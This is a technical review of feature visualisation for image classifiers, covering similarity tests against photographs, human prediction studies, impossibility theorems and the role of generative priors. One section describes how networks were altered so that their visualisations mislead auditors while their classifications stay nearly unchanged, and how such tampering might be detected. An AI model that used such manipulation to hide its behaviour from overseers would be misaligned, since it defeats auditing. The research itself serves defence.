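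A high activation does not show which content produced it. A researcher can find out by removing part of the picture and measuring the score again. The cues for the class "snorkel" were "young individuals and sharks", and adding them raised the share of recognised images from 41% to 94%. To test whether the sharks matter, they could generate 100 pictures from the full prompt and 100 from the prompt without "sharks", using the same noise for both sets. If the average score stays the same, the sharks are incidental. The shark experiment already contains such a comparison, in which the feature's activation was slightly higher for the picture that matched the shark prompt least than for the one that matched it most.

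A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because deleting a word can change the whole composition. The snorkel might become smaller or disappear along with the sharks. For a mower on a lawn, it would be better to ask for gravel, carpet and snow in turn than to delete a word, and to keep only pictures in which the mower is still clearly visible. If the score falls on every other surface, the unit probably responds to grass. If it falls only on snow, the snow more likely caused the drop. A soft prompt has no words to delete, so the researcher has to edit the image itself. Editing alone may lower the score, so the researcher should also test an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture and compare the two.

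## Whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

Removing the sharks from a generated picture and measuring the score again shows how a unit responds to generated pictures. The unit may respond differently to photographs, which are mostly what people use feature visualisation to understand. Researchers have checked whether the network processes both kinds of image alike by comparing the activations they cause, and by asking people to study a visualisation and then predict which photographs excite the unit.

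### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues reason that photographs of cats have paws, fur and whiskers in common, so they should activate some of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. If a visualisation of that output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too. An image that gets a high "cat" score through different units may reveal little about how the network responds to real cats.

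They tested class outputs of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), because everyone knows what a class output is supposed to respond to. For each layer, they passed two images through the network and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of activations. It is 1 if the activations have the same order from weakest to strongest in both images, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. This gives three averages per layer:

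- r_same, between photographs of the same class
- r_diff, between photographs of different classes
- r_vis, between photographs of a class and visualisations of that class

The first two serve as reference levels for the third:

normalised similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A visualisation scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

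Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Comparing all the validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each and compared only a fraction of the pairs. They excluded photographs the network misclassified and the few layers where r_same and r_diff differed by less than 0.01.

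The visualisations scored around 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network (about 90 of the 138 layers), meaning that photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizzas as to visualisations of "cat". The score rose in the last third, and two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

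The search's increase of its target output only partly explains the rise in correlation near the output. In a ranking of 1,000 classes, moving one class from last place to first changes the correlation by only about 0.006, so the other outputs must also have become more similar. But similar activations in late layers can come from different activations in earlier layers.

All the visualisations in this experiment came from the gradient-ascent method of Olah and colleagues, with random transformations and no generator, so the result doesn't directly apply to DGN-AM or guided diffusion.

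### What a score near zero can mean

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed only because they look unlike the network's training images. The researchers recalculated both reference levels with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in both collections were much more similar to one another than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs.

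Unfamiliar subjects therefore don't explain the low scores. But both collections consist of photographs, and the visualisations don't look like photographs of anything. The researchers acknowledge that the visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The choice of lower reference level also puts synthetic images at a disadvantage, because even photographs of different things share features such as smooth areas, natural colours and a subject near the centre. Suppose that photographs correlate at 0.30 within a class and 0.20 between classes, and that a cat visualisation correlates at 0.20 with photographs of cats and 0.10 with photographs of other things. Its normalised similarity is 0, which looks like complete failure, yet it correlates more strongly with cats than with other subjects by 0.10, the same margin as a real photograph of a cat. It scores 0 because it lacks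 the general resemblance that photographs have to one another.

A fourth average, r_cross, would separate these cases. It is the correlation between visualisations of one class and photographs of other classes. The ratio (r_vis − r_cross) / (r_same − r_diff) then measures only the class-specific part of the similarity. In the invented example it is 1. If this ratio were also near 0 in the real network's middle layers, the evidence against the visualisations would be much stronger.

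### How a generator affects the check

Pictures from a good generator look like photographs, so they don't have this disadvantage. But they can score well even if the unit had little or no influence on them.

If a class-conditional generator generates images of lawn mowers with the guidance strength β at zero, they should score close to 1 in every layer because they resemble photographs of mowers, even though the explained network did not influence them. Text-steered methods whose prompt names the class come close to this situation, as does the method of Görgün and colleagues, which fits a new image to the activations that photographs cause. The score is more informative for a generator without class labels. Its unguided images show all sorts of subjects and should score about 0, so a high score for "lawn mower" would mean that something steered the generator towards mowers.

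DGN-AM is harder to assess on CaffeNet, because its generator learned to reproduce photographs' activations in CaffeNet's pool5 layer. If the synthetic images produce natural-looking activations in that layer, that would partly reflect this training.

The closest published result comes from *Feature Accentuation*, whose method exaggerates parts of an existing photograph. Its images correlated with natural images more strongly than natural images correlated with one another, which the paper calls a "super-natural" score. When a strong penalty kept the image close to the original photograph, the scores were excellent in early layers but worse in later ones. Returning the photograph unchanged would also score very well in the early layers, but would explain nothing about the unit.

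Geirhos and colleagues describe a related failure. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cow. A visualisation with realistic cows on grass would pass, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

In the lawn mower example, the check can even give higher scores to pictures for including content that has no effect on the unit. Most photographed mowers stand on lawns, so a picture with a lawn activates the same grass detectors as the photographs do. Suppose that in some layer r_same is 0.30 and r_diff is 0.10, and that pictures of mowers correlate with mower photographs at 0.30 if they include a lawn and 0.22 if the background is white. The lawn pictures then score 1 and the white-background pictures score 0.6. If grass has no effect on the unit, the white-background pictures show more accurately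 what excites it, despite their lower score.

A pass therefore needs support from a test of whether the pictures depend on the learned weights, and the two tests can be combined. The researcher makes one set of pictures with the trained unit and another with a randomised version of it, rescaling the guidance so that it is equally strong. The researcher then runs both sets through the trained network and compares their similarity to photographs of the class. If the two sets score equally well, the generator or the prompt is responsible for the similarity. If only the first set scores well, the learned weights steered the generator towards the class. Even then, the generator may have added a lawn because it was drawing a mower, and only a comparison with unguided pictures of mowers can settle this.

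### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether visualisations help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw two photographs, one that excited a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the one that excited it strongly. They also saw reference images, either made with the method of Olah and colleagues or chosen from the photographs that excite the channel most and least. The photographs to be judged were never among the references.

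In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. They were close to chance without references. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. The researchers had intended the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

The second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. It also varied the number of references. With a single strongly exciting image, accuracy was 64% for synthetic references and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly exciting images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic references and 91% for photographs. The 91% closely matched the first experiment's result for photographs, but the 72% was ten points below its result for synthetic images.

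People can be highly accurate without knowing which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this knowledge more directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. Each of the five reference conditions had 50 participants.

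| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |

Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have scored about 63%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, synthetic images had a utility of about 32 percentage points in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues but only 7 in the covering task.

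This is evidence against the main argument for synthesis, which is that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. If synthetic images did that well, they should have helped more than photographs in this task. But the task may not be sensitive enough to show a difference. The blurred photographs kept only the patch that mattered most to the channel, which almost reveals the answer, yet they didn't help more than the other references. Many channels were hard to predict with any kind of reference, and a square of fixed size may cover only part of what a channel responds to.

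Fel and colleagues found that MACO's pictures did help people in the covering task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a MACO study of this design, which recruited 191 people in September 2023 and showed them four visualisations at a time. MACO has no generator, so its results don't show whether a generator's pictures would help people predict anything. The ratings of EnergyDPS's pictures don't show this either, because they measured clarity rather than prediction.

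*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. Participants again had to tell a strongly exciting photograph from a weakly exciting one. With photographs as references, their accuracy was around 80% for every network. Synthetic references were less helpful for every network on which they were tested. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformer networks, because there was no generally accepted way to visualise their units. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

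The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by drawing the photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic references, and it also fell sharply with photographs as references. So the images that activate a unit most, whether synthetic or real, give people little idea of how it responds to photographs that activate it only fairly strongly.

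Lowering the generator's guidance may be a remedy, because it yields pictures with lower activation. For Zhou and colleagues' tennis feature, the generated pictures showed courts at low activation and balls at high activation. A fair test would include references from several guidance levels and photographs from several activation levels.

### Photographs as an independent judge

The generator has no influence over how a unit responds to an existing photograph. If people conclude from generated pictures that a mower unit responds to grass, measuring the unit's responses to photographs can show that they are wrong. This test requires photographs that were not used to make the visualisation. With DiG-IN, for example, a researcher should leave out the photographs that supplied the starting text.

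The choice of photographs also matters, because they can contain the same associations as the generator's pictures. Suppose that 77% of mower photographs and 20% of other photographs show grass. A unit responds only to mowers, but a viewer who has seen lawns in the generator's pictures believes it responds only to grass. Asked whether a photograph of a mower or one of something else activates the unit, the viewer picks the one with grass, and guesses if both or neither have it. The viewer will be right 78.5% of the time despite the false belief, so accuracy of around 80% does not show that a viewer has identified what the unit responds to.

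Pairs that separate the two explanations solve this problem. The same viewer would always be wrong if shown a mower on gravel and a lawn without a mower. A researcher who suspects that a generator has added something to a visualisation should look for photographs that contain the addition without the main object, and photographs that contain the main object without the addition.

The test is most useful for hidden units and sparse autoencoder features. For a class output, people might predict as well from the name alone, such as "lawn mower", as from any picture, so the test would need a name-only baseline. Cost is a constraint in either case. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human participants.

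Photographs cannot test a visualisation for features that none of them contain. In the four-picture example, the unit responded most to stripes. If the test photographs show only dogs and lawns, someone who has seen a generated dog will predict every response correctly without learning about the stripes, but someone shown the stripes will have to guess, even though the stripes better show what excites the unit most. A planted smiley emoji would go unnoticed for the same reason, unless the researcher added emojis to some of the photographs.

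### Images meant to exceed anything natural

Defenders of synthetic images can reply that these images are supposed to differ from photographs. A stimulus that exaggerates what a unit responds to, and leaves out everything else, may excite it more than any photograph does. XDream's goldfish picture, for instance, excited CaffeNet's goldfish output far more than any ImageNet photograph did. Such a picture need not activate the detectors for water or glass bowls that photographs of goldfish do. On this view, low similarity in the middle layers may mean that the search has removed irrelevant content.

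The reply is a good reason not to expect a normalised similarity of 1, but a less convincing explanation of scores around 0. If the picture exaggerates fins and scales, the units that detect fins and scales in photographs should respond to it strongly. The rank correlation could still be near 0 if there are few such units, because it gives every unit in the layer equal weight. If the same 1% of units are most active for both images and the rest are in unrelated order, the correlation is only about 0.03. The comparison would be more informative if limited to units that affect the output, which a researcher could identify by switching units off while the network processes photographs of goldfish.

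Borowski and colleagues respond that explanations are mainly needed for a network's behaviour on natural inputs, and that freedom from the limits of natural images did not help people predict that behaviour. For that purpose, their results favour photographs, at least over the visualisation method they tested. A researcher looking for ways to make the network fail may still need unnatural images. To test whether a pattern from such an image is relevant, the researcher can paste it into ordinary scenes, as Casper and colleagues did with their patches, and measure whether the unit responds there too.

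## Networks altered so that their visualisations mislead

If a network processes optimised images and photographs along different paths, someone could change its response to optimised images without changing its response to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues did this to two trained networks, so that the visualisations had nothing to do with what the units respond to in photographs. They made all these visualisations without a generator, which leaves open whether a generator would have prevented the deception.

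### New pictures, nearly unchanged classifications

The researchers altered Inception-V1 so that the visualisations of its class outputs showed pictures of their choice, including the *Mona Lisa* and a photograph of puppies. In another version, they shifted the visualisations by 100 places along the list of classes, so each output had the visualisation of an unrelated class. They also altered a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units of one layer had almost the same visualisation. The alterations to both networks change how the units respond to optimised images but leave their responses to natural images almost or entirely unchanged.

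| | Inception-V1 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | From 69.146% to 68.744% | No change |
| Same prediction as before on ImageNet-V2 | 9,952 of 10,000 photographs | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Same prediction as before on NINCO | 5,797 of 5,878 photographs | 5,878 of 5,878 |

The lower two rows are better evidence than accuracy, because two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about many photographs. In their conference summary, Geirhos and colleagues claim "identical behavior on natural input". This was true of the ResNet-50 in their tests, but it is a close approximation for Inception-V1, since the altered network changed its prediction for 48 photographs in one collection and 81 in the other.

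The ResNet-50 pictures stayed misleading when the search started from a photograph instead of noise. Starting from a natural image therefore gives no protection if the search can then move away from natural images. The alteration also worked in an earlier layer and in more than one layer at once. Later papers, including *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024), report similar results for other models, including vision transformers.

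Geirhos and colleagues present their alterations as a proof of concept. They describe a company that wants to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator, but don't know whether this could become realistic. They note that the Inception-V1 alteration misleads only about the units it targets, and that people could easily detect a given alteration once they knew about it. They expect new alterations to follow, as has happened with adversarial attacks on classifiers.

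The photographs that most excite a unit can be used to check its visualisation. Bareeva and colleagues compared the top 100 test photographs for a unit before and after the network was altered. In two cases, about 91 and 72 of the photographs were the same, and the top ones still showed mostly the same subject. An auditor who has only the altered network can therefore look for units whose visualisation and top photographs show different things. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, but it is a good reason not to rely on the visualisation.

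### What "unreliable" means

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can give a unit a different picture while the unit still behaves as before on the test data that matter. They then give a formula that means something else. It calls a method m unreliable if there are two units u and v for which

m(u) = m(v), but u and v behave differently

The wording describes units that behave the same but have different images, while the formula describes units that behave differently but have the same image. A method that produced the same image for every unit would be reliable according to the wording, because nobody could change its images, but unreliable according to the formula, because units that behave differently would share an image.

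The experiments demonstrate both failures. The altered Inception-V1 outputs have new pictures but behave almost as before, and the 512 units in the ResNet-50 have nearly the same picture although they respond to different things. The failure in the formula is more worrying for someone who looks at a picture to learn what a unit does, because one picture is then compatible with several kinds of behaviour.

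The argument from the experiments can be set out as follows.

1. The original unit and the altered unit behave the same on natural images.
2. The visualisation method gives them different pictures.
3. If behaviour on natural images fixed the picture, units with the same behaviour would have the same picture.

Behaviour on natural images therefore does not fix the visualisation. The argument is valid, and the third premise is true by the meaning of "fixed". The first premise is only approximately true of Inception-V1, but a change in fewer than 2% of predictions can hardly explain why the visualisation of a class output now shows the *Mona Lisa*.

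Inferring a unit's behaviour from its visualisation therefore requires a further assumption, for example that ordinary training makes the unit respond to optimised images for the same reasons as it responds to photographs. The results from altered networks do not prove that visualisations of unaltered networks are wrong, so the researchers looked for separate evidence by comparing activations layer by layer in an unaltered Inception-V1.

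### Whether the picture is true of the altered unit

One can object that the visualisation is correct, because the altered unit does respond to the image that the search found. The added parts belong to the network, so the researchers changed what the unit does, and the search found that change. If optimised images count as relevant test data, the two units behave differently, so the first premise is false and the case no longer fits the definition.

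Geirhos and colleagues describe an altered unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a visualisation of a donut. The unit does respond to the visualisation itself, but people usually draw a broader conclusion from such an image. A viewer would conclude that the unit responds to donuts, but it does not respond to a photograph of one. Among images of donuts, it responds only to the visualisation and others produced by a similar search, and the viewer cannot tell this from the picture.

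By contrast, pasting the smiley emoji that Casper and colleagues planted in their classifier into an ordinary photograph can change the classification. A visualisation of the emoji therefore helps predict how the classifier treats photographs, or at least edited ones.

An unaltered network can have the same gap. The coloured noise that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper excites the bell pepper output, but viewers can learn almost nothing from it about how the network recognises peppers. The noise is unlikely to mislead them, because they can see that it doesn't look like anything. The altered networks show that a recognisable picture can be just as uninformative about how a network processes photographs.

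The objection is stronger if the purpose is to find any input that makes the network behave unexpectedly. The picture of the donut is then a discovery, since no photograph would have revealed the response. The auditor would still have to test photographs to learn that the unit responds to feathers.

### What the highest point reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove general results about how much a visualisation can reveal. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every image a score between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation, which returns the highest- and lowest-scoring images and their scores. A viewer then applies some rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

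The viewer can always guess halfway between the highest and lowest scores, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that for many classes of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function the unit computes, there is another function in the same class with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

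An image with a single pixel is enough to see why. Let x be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and consider two possible units:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

Both scores rise steadily from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the two units have the same visualisation. For a mid-grey pixel, with x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Any single prediction for grey is therefore wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the units, and higher powers bring this figure arbitrarily close to 0.5. The viewer can't tell whether grey excites the unit nearly as much as white or hardly more than black. The proof in the paper uses functions made of straight segments, which a neural network can reproduce exactly.

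Knowing more about the function helps only if the knowledge is very restrictive.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict its value at a new input? | Can the viewer tell whether the value is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, or it only rises or only falls | No | No |
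| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No, but the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | No, except in special cases | No, except in special cases |
| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

In the one-pixel example, with black as 0 and white as 1, limiting the score's rate of change to 1 removes all doubt, because only the straight line f(x) = x then fits both end points. If the limit is 2 or more, the viewer again has no guarantee better than the halfway guess. The limit for a real classifier is probably high, since a barely visible change to an image of a school bus can make the network answer "ostrich".

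It may seem surprising that a linear unit is unpredictable. Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and the unit computes

f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − c)x₁ − cx₂ + c

For every c between 0 and 1, the score is highest, at 1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest, at 0, when the colours are reversed. The visualisation is therefore the same for every c, but an all-black image scores c. Because brightness has limits, the search pushes each pixel to one end of its range, so the result shows which pixels should be bright but not how much each one matters.

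A prior can supply the missing information here. Suppose the search maximises the score minus λ times the squared distance from mid-grey. A pixel with weight w in a linear unit then settles at ½ + w/(2λ), if λ is large enough to keep it within the allowed range. Pixels with larger positive or negative weights end up further from grey, so the picture shows their relative weights. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in this way. Real units are rarely linear, however.

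### How much the theorems prove

The theorems concern the worst case. For every unit a viewer predicts correctly, there could be another with the same visualisation that the viewer would get wrong. The theorems don't show how often training produces such misleading units, so they are consistent with the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people who saw synthetic references chose the right photograph 82% of the time. Those units may have suited the way people interpret pictures, but viewers currently have no way to know in advance whether they will misread a unit.

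Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. They leave open how likely this is, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

The theorems apply to both synthetic images and the photographs that excite a unit most. As the researchers acknowledge, two simple functions can have the same five or ten peaks and differ everywhere else. If the unit could be any function, even a million measurements don't determine its response to the next image. However, a random sample of photographs supports an estimate of how the unit behaves on photographs in general, without any assumption about the unit. Images found by searching for the highest score are not a random sample, so they don't support such an estimate.

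If simple functions are more predictable, simple units should be easier to interpret. The researchers checked this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people understood them. They started a search from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and another measure of straightness showed almost no correlation (0.02). The researchers call this very preliminary evidence, which seems right because the result depends on the choice of measure.

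### Why an ideal prior would prevent the deception

The altered networks can mislead because optimised images look nothing like photographs. When proving that such networks exist, Geirhos and colleagues explicitly assume that the images produced during the search never overlap with natural ones. A generator is meant to make the two overlap.

For an ideal generator, a short proof shows that the deception must fail. Let s₁ be the original unit's score and s₂ the altered unit's score, and suppose they agree on every image that has a probability above zero under the prior p. Then, for every image x and every guidance strength β,

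p(x) · exp(βs₁(x)) = p(x) · exp(βs₂(x))

because the scores are equal where p(x) is positive and both sides are zero elsewhere. The sums over all images, Z₁ and Z₂, are therefore equal too, and so are the two tilted distributions.

If the prior contains only natural images, the original and altered networks will therefore produce the same distribution of pictures, however strong the guidance is. The proof relies on Zhou and colleagues' definition, under which guidance never adds images that the prior excludes.

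The reverse is also true. If two units have the same tilted distribution at some β above zero, then exp(β(s₁(x) − s₂(x))) equals Z₁/Z₂ wherever p(x) is positive, so their scores differ there by at most a constant. The ideal distribution therefore determines a unit's behaviour on natural images, up to that constant. The impossibility theorems do not apply to this distribution, because it contains far more information than the two extreme images. But viewers see only a few samples, which many different units could have produced.

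The drawback of this protection is that if the pictures are the same for both networks, they can't reveal that anyone has altered one of them. The altered network still responds to optimised images, but the prior hides that response, just as it hid the stripes that the generator in the four-picture example could not draw. An auditor looking for planted behaviour will see ordinary pictures and may conclude that the network is sound.

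### Real generators

The proof requires the two scores to agree exactly. If they differ by up to ε on the prior's images, the probability of an image can differ between the two tilted distributions by a factor of up to exp(2βε). This bound grows with the guidance strength β. For ε = 0.1, it is 1.22 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 10.

Rare but large disagreements between the altered and original networks are more serious, because an alteration that hardly affects accuracy could still dominate the visualisation. The altered Inception-V1's prediction differed from the original's on about 0.5% of the ImageNet-V2 photographs. Suppose that an altered unit scores 10 points higher than the original on 0.5% of a generator's images and the same on all others, and that the original unit scores neither group higher than the other. Those images would then make up 43% of the altered unit's samples at β = 0.5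 and 99% at β = 1.

A real generator's images are also not quite natural. The DeePSim generators, for example, tend to produce abstract textures, which an altered network might respond to as it does to other synthetic images. In principle, a diffusion model that adds random noise at every step gives every possible image some probability, so requiring the scores to agree wherever the prior is positive would mean they also agree on the misleading images.

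The way a method draws its samples may also matter. EnergyDPS starts by scoring image estimates made from almost pure noise. If the altered unit responds to these estimates, it could steer the picture from the start, even when the finished image looks like a photograph. The proof covers only exact samples from the tilted distribution, and EnergyDPS produces approximate ones.

Geirhos and colleagues did not test their altered networks with a generator. They varied the starting image and the random transformations, but always used a version of the search by Olah and colleagues. Bareeva and colleagues, who search over pixels or frequencies in their main experiments, state that they have not tested every visualisation technique. It is therefore unknown whether real generators give any protection against such alterations.

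The closest evidence comes from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Visualisations and photographs excite its units to more similar degrees than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and some photographs excite a unit more than its visualisation does. Altering the network still made the visualisations of a whole layer nearly identical, but accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%, whereas the same alteration did not reduce accuracy in the ordinary ResNet-50. This suggests that deceptive alterations reduce accuracy more as visualisations become more like photographs. But the drop was tiny, and these visualisations still looked very different from photographs, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen with a good generator.

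Geirhos and colleagues have published their code, so this can be tested directly. A researcher would visualise the same unit in the original and altered networks, using the same generator, guidance strength and random seeds. The generator has prevented the deception if the pictures differ no more between networks than between seeds, but not if the altered unit's pictures resemble the planted image. The generator might also turn the planted image into something it can draw, such as an ordinary portrait in place of the *Mona Lisa*. That outcome would be the hardest to notice, because the picture would look natural but be unrelated to the photographs that excite the unit. Repeating the search without a generator would help, since the planted image should then appear.
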